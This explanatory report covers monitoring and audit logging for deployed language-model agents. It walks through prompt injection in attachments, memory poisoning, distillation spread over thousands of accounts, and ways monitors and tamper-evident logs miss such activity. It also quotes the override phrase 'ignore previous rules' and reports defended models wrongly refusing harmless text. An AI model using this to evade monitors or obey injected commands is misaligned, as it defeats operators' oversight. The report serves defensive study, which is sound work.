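| Raw prompt text | Commands aimed at the model, or symbols that imitate the end of the user's text | A programmer pastes code containing those symbols |
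| Identifier, search rank and hash of each retrieved passage | A document that often precedes violations, or a passage that someone altered | An editor corrects a spelling mistake |
| The document's source, author and age | A sudden edit to a busy public page | A shop updates its returns page before Christmas |
| Retrieved text | Commands inside a page that should only inform | A page from an instruction manual |
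| Structure of a tool's output | Long text in a field meant for "yes" or "no" | A supplier adds a field in a software update |
| Whether the output reads as data or as an instruction | A command hidden in a search result | A manager's email asks a colleague to delete a folder |
| Position of outside text in the prompt | Text at the end, where a model is more likely to obey it | The client always puts the newest result last |

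A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. The paper treats position as a contributing factor, not a cause, so it is more useful for investigations than for alerts.

### Gradual response manipulation

Zhang and colleagues use this term for a distortion of the model's answers that builds up over many steps. A user can work up to a forbidden request through harmless-looking ones, plant false entries in the model's memory, or give bad answers high ratings. In their medical example, someone plants a false record in an agent's memory. When a clinician later asks about a dose, the agent gives a dangerous answer that follows logically from that record.

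| Recorded | What it could reveal | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score for each turn | A conversation sliding towards a request the model would have refused at the start | A nurse moves from symptoms to overdose limits |
| Distance of the model's internal state from its starting point | Steady movement towards a restricted subject | A long conversation changes subject |
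| Earlier turns still in the model's context | An early instruction that survives when the system shortens the history | An early request for short answers survives too |
| Memory writes, with author and hash | A change by someone without authority | A new doctor, not yet on the staff list, corrects a record |
| Memory entries behind each answer | An entry that recurs behind unsafe answers | An entry that the agent uses for almost every answer |
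| Ratio of trusted to untrusted sources | Growing reliance on the open web | News breaks that no internal document covers |
| Ratings compared with safety scores | Users rewarding unsafe answers | Users dislike refusals, even correct ones |
| Tone of answers on restricted subjects | A model that has learned to please | Staff rewrite the instructions to sound warmer |
| Timing and origin of ratings | Automated accounts | The company emails customers to ask for ratings |

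The paper describes an abrupt or sustained fall in safety scores as a strong warning, but doesn't specify how large the fall must be or how many turns it must last. A running total like CUSUM would suit a sustained fall, as long as the log also records which classifier version produced each score. Otherwise, an update to the classifier could look like a change in the user's behavior.

### Model drift

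Drift can begin with a change in what users ask, in the feedback the system learns from, or in the documents, settings and outside services it depends on. In one example, a fault in a data pipeline fills a legal agent's document index with outdated case law. The agent then cites superseded rulings, although nobody has attacked it.

| Recorded | What it could reveal | Innocent event that looks the same |
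|---|---|---|
| Distance between current prompts and a reference set | An attacker flooding the system with chosen phrases | A product launch brings new questions |
| Frequency of each type of request | An unexplained surge | A tax deadline |
| Scores from the model that rates answers during learning | Feedback that favours one kind of action | Engineers recalibrate the scoring |
| Task success beside policy compliance | Happier users and more violations at once | A popular feature and a stricter filter launch together |
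| Version, refresh date and source quality of the index | Stale or replaced documents | A planned replacement of the whole manual |
| Changes to instructions and settings, with approvals | An unauthorised change | An engineer makes an urgent repair before filing the approval |
| Identity of outside models and tools | A supplier's unannounced update | A supplier renames a version without altering it |

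None of these seven measurements shows directly whether the answers are right. The paper puts fact-checking in a separate category, misinformation, so an operator who implemented only the drift log could miss a decline in accuracy that left inputs, ratings and settings unchanged. Staff would still need to mark a weekly sample of the refund agent's answers.

### Application misuse

Here a user breaks the application's rules, or the application's tools have more power than they need. Automation that publishes or acts without review can then spread the harm.

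| Recorded | What it could reveal | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between refused requests | Rewording until one succeeds | An honest customer explains a wrongly refused claim again |
| Changes in the type of request | A jump from harmless questions to sensitive data | A developer reads the documentation, then runs code |
| Details of tool calls | An abnormally large payment | A business returns 40 chairs |
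| User's identity and the privilege of the tool | A junior user triggering an administrator's action | A manager delegated the task, but the permission record is out of date |
| Important actions without approval | Automation bypassing its reviewers | A manager approved by phone |
| Time between an action and its reversal | Automation that misfires or that someone is exploiting | A customer changes her mind |

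The paper suggests blocking a call to a payment tool when the amount is unusually large, for example if the tool normally handles less than $1,000. This is practical because the software can compare two numbers. Similarity between refused requests is harder to use, because people whose valid claims were refused are among those with the most reason to rephrase them.

### One record for all four threats

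The four tables contain 29 kinds of evidence, but an engineer can calculate many of them months later if the log kept the text. Examples include the similarity of two refused requests, the frequency of each type of request and the distance from a reference set. A minimal record needs only what nobody can reconstruct afterwards, and ten such fields cover almost all of the 29 kinds. The exception is the model's internal state, which is available only to someone who runs the model.

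| Field | Injection | Manipulation | Drift | Misuse | What the operator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, order, conversation and account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The sequence of events and the link between a user's conversations |
| Text the model received and produced, with the source and position of each input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any chance to run a better monitor on old traffic |
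| Safety or intent score, and the decision to allow or refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | What the monitor decided at the time |
| Document identifier, author and date | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Which document misled the model, and who else received it |
| Tool, details of the call and result | Yes | – | – | Yes | What the agent did, as opposed to what it wrote |
| User's rating | – | Yes | Yes | – | Evidence that feedback is steering the system |
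| Memory entries read and written, with author | – | Yes | – | – | The origin of a false memory and the other answers it affected |
| Versions of model, instructions, index, tools and classifiers, with approvals | – | – | Yes | – | The date and probable cause of a decline |
| Acting identity, permission and approval | – | – | – | Yes | Whether an action was authorised |
| Time of any reversal | – | – | – | Yes | Which automated actions people keep undoing |

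An application writes one record per event and leaves out fields that don't apply. Three fields are used for all four threats, three for two or three of them, and four for only one.

Dropping a field because it helps with only one threat would be a mistake. The version field takes up a few dozen bytes, but without it the legal firm could see that citations had worsened and not know which refresh of the index to reverse. The threat model is a better basis for deciding which fields to drop. If the refund agent has no long-term memory and doesn't learn from ratings, the shop can delete the memory and ratings fields and keep the other eight.

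Dropping part of a field can do as much damage. Suppose the shop logs the text of an invoice but not the label that identifies it as an attachment. The line hidden in the invoice will look like something the customer typed, so an investigator may suspect the customer and miss that the shop needs to change how it reads attachments.

### Two other lists

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, maintained by a US non-profit. Its short entry on "AI Telemetry Logging" advises operators to log a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The last two are worth adding to the minimal record, because a company with several agents needs to know which one acted, and an agent that installs software may gain abilities that its threat model doesn't cover.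 MITRE adds that logging may deter intruders who want to stay hidden.

The other parts of the record appear elsewhere in the catalogue. MITRE recommends logging the decisions of guardrails, the filters around a model, and auditing memory reads and writes that matter for security. It also suggests watching for an agent that repeatedly updates its own memory. But ATLAS catalogues adversaries' behaviour and presents drift as a possible sign of tampering, so an operator working only from ATLAS would have little reason to record the faulty refresh that damaged the legal agent.

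*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, starts from the defences. Its tables give each security control an identifier and list the threats it reduces, which come from two existing catalogues. RAND links regular monitoring of interactions with a model to 19 threats when a company uses the model internally, but to only nine when it builds the model into a product for outsiders. The table doesn't explain the difference, which is odd because outsiders seem at least as likely to attack.

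RAND ranks its controls by a weighted sum of the threats they address and calls the order a starting point. The ranking can help a team decide what to fund first, but it doesn't specify what to record. It also doesn't measure how well a control works, since a monitor that caught 5% of prompt injections would be linked to that threat in the same way as one that caught 95%. Zhang and colleagues' tables are more useful to the engineer who has to write the log, but they don't measure performance either.

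### No measured detection and no tested thresholds

Zhang and colleagues did not build their scheme or run it on real or simulated traffic. They report no recall, false positive rate or comparison with a simpler log. They give reasons to record each field but no evidence of how often it would expose the threat.

The paper's numbers are illustrations. It suggests an immediate alert if, for example, 80% of retrieved text suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. A planned replacement of a manual would trigger that alert. If "new" meant added within the past week, a faulty pipeline that replaced 5% of the original documents each week would not trigger it, even though none of the originals would be left after 20 weeks. For another threat, the paper mentions requests of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), a threshold a lawyer could exceed by uploading a long contract.

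The paper also leaves most of the response open. It recommends ranking alerts by severity, tracing each incident to its cause, and containing it, for example by disabling an interface or restoring an earlier model. An operator still has to decide which score should wake someone up and how to divide a tolerable number of false alerts among 29 measurements, which don't yet cover the other ten categories.

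### Suspicious words in harmless text

Several of the proposed checks look for imperative phrases such as "ignore previous rules". *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of how often such words cause false alarms. It has three sets of 113 harmless sentences, with one, two or three words typical of injections in each sentence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several classifiers on it. One of them, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% (12 of 113) of those with three. Two others flagged none, but the test contains no attacks, so it doesn't show whether they would catch real injections.

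Defences built into the model can make the same mistake. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of harmless samples containing trigger words. One of these samples was documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. A second method, SecAlign, wrongly refused only 3.3% to 6.7% of general text, but 45% to 65% of harmless text about security. The test had only 61 samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

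Raising the alert threshold may not help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on difficult harmless texts from outside sources. Every type of detector flagged more than 10% of them, even at the most favourable threshold that kept a combined measure of precision and recall at 0.95 or higher. The strongest detector often assigned high confidence to its errors. Training on more harmless examples almost eliminated mistakes on the benchmark's own texts but left most of those on outside texts.

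Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate instruction can look exactly like a malicious one. They propose continually adding to the collection of suspicious patterns, using shared benchmarks and feedback from live systems. The PIDS-Bench result suggests that more examples may not be enough, at least for detectors that rely on vocabulary.

These tests use deliberately difficult text, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Suppose 400 of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations contain such text and a detector flags 10% of them. If there is one real injection a day, staff will read 40 false alerts to find it. The shop would do better to log the detector's score and base alerts on its own rule, which compares refund reasons with delivery records. That rule will miss an injection that changes only what the agent tells a customer, so the shop should also read a sample of the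 high-scoring conversations.

### What it costs to log everything

The paper discusses the delay that monitoring causes but not the cost of storage. To limit the delay, it recommends simple filters for all traffic and a language model for risky or ambiguous cases, much like the cascades that Anthropic and Google use.

Storing text is cheap. Suppose the refund agent calls its model six times per conversation and each prompt has 8,000 tokens, or about 32 kilobytes. Storing every prompt in full takes 3.8 gigabytes a day, or 1.4 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year's prompts costs $28 a month. Most of that text is repeated, because the client resends the instructions and earlier turns with each call. If a conversation contains only 12 kilobytes of new text, storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash cuts the volume to a sixteenth.

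The same prompts contain 960 million tokens a day. Analysing them with a small classifier at ten cents per million tokens would cost about $2,900 a month, roughly 100 times the cost of storing them. Because storage is so much cheaper, there is good reason to store text that isn't monitored yet.

If a model represents each token internally with 8,192 two-byte numbers, saving this internal state for every token would take 131 megabytes per call and almost 16 terabytes a day. Saving it for only one token per call would take two gigabytes a day. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking internal state to detect manipulation but don't say how much of it to keep.

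A full log is also a target for thieves. The paper describes a travel agent whose logging system stores customers' card numbers and security codes in plain text. It recommends measuring the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before storage, and monitoring who searches the logs. The shop can replace each card number with a code computed using a secret key, so that the same card always produces the same code. Investigators could still find several accounts that use one card, but a thief couldn't spend money with the code. Free text is harder to mask reliably, so retention periods and privacy law have to set some of the limits on storing it.

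### Logs that an attacker can alter

All these monitors depend on an accurate log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage where entries can be added but not changed.

Many designs add a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, each entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, which is calculated from those two and the entry's contents. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does the link from entry 51. An operator can still erase old message texts without breaking the chain, because the hashes don't cover the encrypted texts. After that, an investigator can prove that a decision took place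 but can't read the conversation that led to it.

Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash. Deleting the end is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the first 900 entries of a valid chain of 1,000 are themselves a valid chain. To detect either change, the operator has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere that the log's administrator can't change.

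A hash chain doesn't reveal an event that the agent's software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident design meant to add less than a millisecond per event, but explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete.

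RAND recommends tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs but links them to only three threats. That count probably understates their value, since the monitoring that RAND links to 19 threats is only as reliable as the logs it uses.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a remedy in their entry on live data poisoning, where they suggest comparing the events the client sent with those the analysis system received. The shop could likewise compare its agent's log with the payment service's records. If the agent's log has 409 refunds for Tuesday and the payment service has 412, someone needs to find the three missing from the log. A wrongly refused claim leaves no payment to compare, so the shop should also record messages at a gateway that all of the agent's traffic has to pass through.

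### The authors' answers to objections

The paper considers three alternatives to monitoring. One is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The paper argues that these tests are occasional and cover only the attacks the testers foresee. This is true, but the paper's fourteen categories were also chosen in advance. Monitoring has an advantage because it stores text that investigators can later search for a threat nobody foresaw.

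They argue that guardrails aren't enough because a guardrail judges individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions and can't follow a problem across the whole application. This is persuasive for memory that is poisoned in one session and used in another, but less so for an oversized payment, which a limit in the payment service stops more reliably than any log. They also argue that training models to behave safely isn't enough, because no model can be perfect.

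These replies show that the alternatives leave gaps, but an operator may not need to monitor all fourteen categories, and the benefit may not justify the false alarms and the stored private data. A company with one low-risk agent could accept every reply and still reasonably start with eight fields.

The paper also says that rigorous audit logging is infeasible when an outside company hosts the model and reveals nothing about its workings, and it asks cloud providers to offer more access. This is less of a problem for the minimal record, because the shop can record everything it sends to a hosted model, everything it gets back, and every tool call its own software makes. It can't record the model's internal state, and it may not learn that the provider has changed the model unless the provider announces it. Sending the model a fixed set of test questions every day would give the shop some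 chance of noticing an unannounced change.

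## Detecting misuse spread over many accounts and requests

Most of the monitors described so far evaluate a single request, conversation or customer, so they will miss misuse in which every request is harmless and every account looks ordinary. The best-documented example is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing this to another company's model without permission is the threat that Zhang and colleagues list as copying a model through its interface.

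Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

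### Why a limit on each account fails

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. If spread over a month, that is 22 a day, fewer than many programmers send to a coding assistant. But some accounts were much more active. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

The differences are even larger in Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese companies. The last two columns are calculated by division.

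| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped the average Alibaba account at the peak, but none of the others. A limit of ten a day would have stopped Xiaomi's average account too, but not Moonshot's accounts. It would also block many paying customers before noon.

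The operator can estimate the effect of such a limit from the amount of data a copier needs. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the datasets for the main training step at around a million prompts. Collecting a million answers would take about 1,500 accounts at 670 exchanges per account, or about 18,000 accounts at 56. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, so even the stricter limit would only make copying more expensive.

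### Choosing what to count

The threat model should specify what the attacker has to accumulate and where. Someone who wants one dangerous recipe needs only one answer, so the monitor should judge each request. A customer who tests the refund agent's limits learns them over weeks, so the shop counts claims per account. Someone distilling a model needs a training set and can collect the answers through any mix of accounts, so the monitor should cover the whole campaign, meaning all the traffic that serves one purpose.

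An operator can't observe a campaign directly, so it has to infer from what accounts have in common that one organisation controls them. Most deployed defences against model copying don't make this inference because they analyse one account at a time, as *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines a defence that stores a user's past requests and blocks the user when those requests together give enough evidence of misuse. But that defence needs a stable identifier, and an attacker who changes accounts starts again with a clean history.

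The choice also affects how a provider responds to misuse. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

### Linking accounts

To group accounts, the operator needs fields that two accounts can share. Anthropic used several of these fields in its investigations. The last row comes from a 2026 joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The innocent explanations are illustrative.

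| Field | Sign of a single operator | Innocent users who look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | Many accounts on one card | A company paying for its staff |
| Network address | Accounts that connect through the same servers | Students at one university |
| Timing | Accounts that start, stop and change task together | Customers of an app that runs a nightly job |
| Prompt similarity | One template with small variations | Users of an app that adds the same instructions to every question |
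| Request metadata (technical details sent with each request) | The same unusual settings, or details that match a known person | Developers who copied the same sample code |
| Use by new accounts | Maximum use from the first day | A start-up on launch day |

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a switch suggests coordination because thousands of unrelated accounts rarely move the same repetitive task to a new model at the same time, even though many customers try a new model on its first day.

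Linking accounts that share a field, such as a network address, can produce many false links even if innocent users rarely match, because there are so many pairs of accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one innocent pair in 10 million creates about 50,000 false links. Requiring two fields to match reduces false links if the fields are independent. If one innocent pair in 10,000 shares a network address and one in 10,000 sends similar prompts, only one in 100 million should do both, which leaves about 5,000 false links. But students who share a university network may also share a homework assignment, so the real number would be higher.

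False links can also connect unrelated accounts. Suppose Ana's account shares a card with Ben's, Ben's shares an office network with Carla's, and Carla uses the same app as 3,000 strangers. Software that merges every linked account will put all of these people in one group. A safer rule adds an account to a group only if it shares two fields with several existing members. The log should also record the reason for each link, so that an investigator can remove a false one without breaking up the whole group.

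Proxy services cause the most difficult errors because their accounts do share an operator. The 20,000-account network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In a separate investigation of biological research, Anthropic found that one apparent user was a reseller's account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some proxies also use stolen access keys, so the named owner of a suspicious account may be a victim. Even a correctly identified group of accounts may not belong to one company. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

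The response should allow for these errors. Anthropic can require the user of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and ban the account only if the check fails. An honest customer can pass the check but has to hand over more personal data.

One provider's logs may also contain only part of a campaign. The three agencies describe companies that spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which automatically obscure details about the user. The agencies recommend that providers compare activity with one another. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud platforms.

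### Adding up weak signals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes how each query is plausible alone, while the suspicious signal builds up only over a window of requests. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations over time, and the same addition works across accounts.

Suppose a classifier flags a certain style of prompt in 10% of ordinary requests and 12% of a campaign's requests. Among 50 requests, an ordinary account should have about five flagged prompts and a campaign account about six. Chance alone varies the count by about two, so a difference of one is too small to identify the campaign's accounts.

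Now suppose the operator has linked 400 such accounts. Together they send 20,000 requests, of which about 2,000 should have the style if the accounts are ordinary. The campaign produces 2,400. Chance varies this total by only about 42, so the excess is more than nine standard deviations. With *p* for the ordinary share, *q* for the group's share and *n* for the number of requests, the expected deviation is:

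deviation = (q − p) × √n ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of requests, so 400 times as many requests make it 20 times as strong.

Mixed traffic weakens the evidence much faster. If only a tenth of the group's requests belong to the campaign, the excess falls from 400 to 40, which is less than one standard deviation. To get back to nine standard deviations, the operator would need 100 times as many requests. Wrongly linking innocent accounts to the group has the same effect, so a larger group isn't necessarily better evidence.

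The operator also has to allow for the number of groups it checks. Among a million innocent groups, about 1,350 would exceed three standard deviations by chance, while the expected number exceeding five is below one. These figures hold only if all innocent groups have the same 10% share, which is unrealistic. A firm of data analysts might use the style in 15% of its requests every day, and the more requests the operator adds up, the more suspicious the firm will look. A high total shows that a group is unusual but not why, so someone still has to investigate.

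### How far back to look

The time window determines which campaigns a monitor can detect. Suppose 40 linked accounts each send five requests a day, with the same 12% share, and the alert threshold is three standard deviations.

| Window | Requests | Expected deviation | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 0.9 | No |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 2.5 | Usually not |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 5.2 | Yes |

If the accounts are new, the total should pass the threshold around the eleventh day, when the campaign will have received about 2,200 answers. With a one-day window, the total would pass the threshold on only about 3% of days, so the first alert would come after about a month on average.

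A long window can hide a short campaign. If a busier group sends 2,000 requests a day and works for the campaign on only two days, the deviation is 4.2 over those two days but 1.1 over a 30-day window that includes 28 ordinary days. An operator therefore needs to run several windows at once, with thresholds high enough that together they don't produce too many false alarms.

The total over the window also has to be kept for the group instead of for each account. If the operator bans an account on day nine and the proxy service replaces it on day ten, a per-account total restarts at zero. The group's total carries over if the software links the replacement to the earlier accounts, so the operator has to keep the linking fields of banned accounts for at least as long as the window.

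### An experiment on misuse split among accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. The paper covers hacking rather than distillation, but both are hard to detect for the same reason, which is that each account does only a harmless-looking part of the task.

The monitor works in two stages. First, a language model gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, using only the conversation of the agent that sent it. Software then places the request in a cluster with similar earlier requests, whoever sent them, and keeps a list of each cluster's most suspicious entries, without duplicates. If the highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a second check reviews those entries together to decide whether to refuse the current request. A single request that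 scores high also goes to this check. Adding only the highest scores prevents a popular, harmless subject from triggering an alert through volume alone.

The baseline was a standard monitor that used the same language model but evaluated each conversation separately. The team hid 50 attack tasks in harmless coding and web-chat traffic, and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic.

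| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

For 27,200 harmless conversations, the last two rows correspond to about 2,450 wrong refusals by the standard monitor and 1,170 by the new one. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added little delay for about 99% of traffic, because few requests reached the second check. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have received useful answers before then.

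These error rates are too high for general use. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 4.3% false positive rate means 430,000 wrong refusals a day. Harmful conversations were also far more common in the test than the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the chat service, and the team found that the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The method seems better suited to choosing groups for an investigator to examine than to refusing requests automatically.

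Unlike the linking fields, clustering by content can connect accounts whose owner has disguised both the card and the network address they share. But it will also group strangers doing similar work, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring* names harmless coordination as a known source of error in detecting groups of accounts.

### Judging a whole conversation

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied a harmful task split into steps within one conversation. One monitor judged each of the agent's messages alone, while another read everything up to that point. They set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Recall was 78.4% for the monitor that judged messages alone and 95.6% for the one that also read the earlier conversation.

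The sequence monitor was worse at identifying when the harm began. The researchers marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. At its best threshold, the sequence monitor placed its first flag inside that window in 16.6% of cases, compared with 33.4% for the single-message monitor. Almost all the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. A third monitor, which read the whole sequence but scored only what the agent was doing, kept recall at 94.3% and raised the share of well-timed flags to 43.3%.

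Acting on early flags can mean punishing people for harm that never happens. The team also tested conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and on most of the models they tried, the monitors that scored the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. An operator that adds up flags across accounts should therefore record whether the agent complied. Otherwise, a user whose requests the agent refused will count as heavily as one it helped.

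Reading sequences also takes more computation. In a 60-message conversation, a monitor that rereads everything at each new message processes 1,830 messages instead of 60, although software can reuse some of the work. One language model wrote all the conversations behind the results, and other models marked where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark do not show how well a monitor would handle a determined attacker who adapts to it.

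### Commercial interest and evidence outsiders can't check

Anthropic sells the model it accuses others of copying, and its account of the campaigns supports policies it already favoured. In its February post, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported such restrictions. A memo from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as part of an American effort to keep the competitive order aligned with US interests. A reader of Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms also bind American academics and small developers, because they forbid any competitor from training on Claude's answers.

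OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare, and Google described one that used 100,000 queries. Both companies have the same commercial interest as Anthropic. The three US agencies later named six companies, including the three in Anthropic's first report. The agencies' account is stronger support, but the US government is competing with China, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September 2025.

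Anthropic's logs can establish well that many accounts acted together. That a particular company controlled them is a separate claim, which Anthropic bases on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these matches without the underlying records. According to TechInformed, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly when it published its article.

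The third claim, that the companies used the answers for training, is the hardest to establish from traffic, as a discussion hosted by Latent Space explained. For example, a company that compares Claude with its own model also sends thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's public product plans, but this is still an inference. An independent auditor could test the second and third claims without publishing users' data by examining a sample of the records under confidentiality.

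An operator can act without settling all three claims. Coordinated fraudulent accounts break its rules no matter who runs them, so the first claim is enough to justify blocking them, but not to justify publicly accusing a company.

The absence of an accusation is weak evidence too. In June 2026, Interconnected argued that if Anthropic had caught the large Chinese technology companies, it would have named them. In September, Anthropic described Alibaba's campaign as the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, before Anthropic published its first list of three companies.

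Experts also disagree about how much the copying helped, which matters because a threshold depends on the loss it prevents. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. Toner (2026), in testimony for the US Senate, found strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation but called it far from the only factor in their progress. Lambert considers some of the reported samples very small, enough for a limited training experiment. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of Anthropic's February total, and most of the rest were MiniMax's, so counting all three companies' exchanges as one threat would mostly measure MiniMax.

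### The privacy cost of linking

To link accounts, an operator has to compare accounts of people who have done nothing suspicious, because the operator can't know in advance which ones belong together. Linking can also identify individuals, as when Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem.

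Some of the people affected never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Those requests contained internal company documents and working passwords, and Anthropic's published report describes what several of the customers were doing. Moonshot and DeepSeek caused the exposure, but Anthropic's staff also learned what was in the requests through the investigation.

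An operator can reduce the intrusion by linking accounts in stages. It can replace card numbers and network addresses with keyed codes, as the shop does with its customers' cards, and compare only the codes at first. Investigators would get access to the text only after a group's total passes the threshold, and software would delete links that haven't led to an investigation when the time window ends. This works less well for prompt similarity, because software has to process everyone's text to calculate it. Even with staged linking, the operator can still identify the person behind an account once an investigation is open, and could then report them to the police. The decision to report someone needs a separate threshold.

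## When a flagged user should be reported to the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. Within two weeks, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 without telling the police.

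According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for referral. In the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, an RCMP spokesman confirms that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack.

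O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave more detail in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system detected the account and that staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided that the user had broken the rules, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about whether to contact the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that represents victims' families, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to do so, but the company's leaders decided against it. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also claim two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended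 calling the Canadian authorities. No court has tested these claims.

### Four thresholds

OpenAI's process has at least four thresholds, and an account can cross one without crossing the next. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company published it ten months after the ban, so the reviewers in June 2025 may have worked from a different text.

| Threshold | OpenAI's wording | Purpose | June 2025 |
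|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | "signals that may indicate policy violations or harmful activity" | Choose which accounts people should read | Crossed |
| Human review | Whether the user broke the rules or "may carry out an act of violence" | Judge the flag in context and dismiss false alarms | Completed |
| Account ban | "a bannable offense" | Stop the user from using the service for harm | Crossed |
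| Police referral | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Protect people outside the service | Not crossed |

Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm also get a longer investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria.

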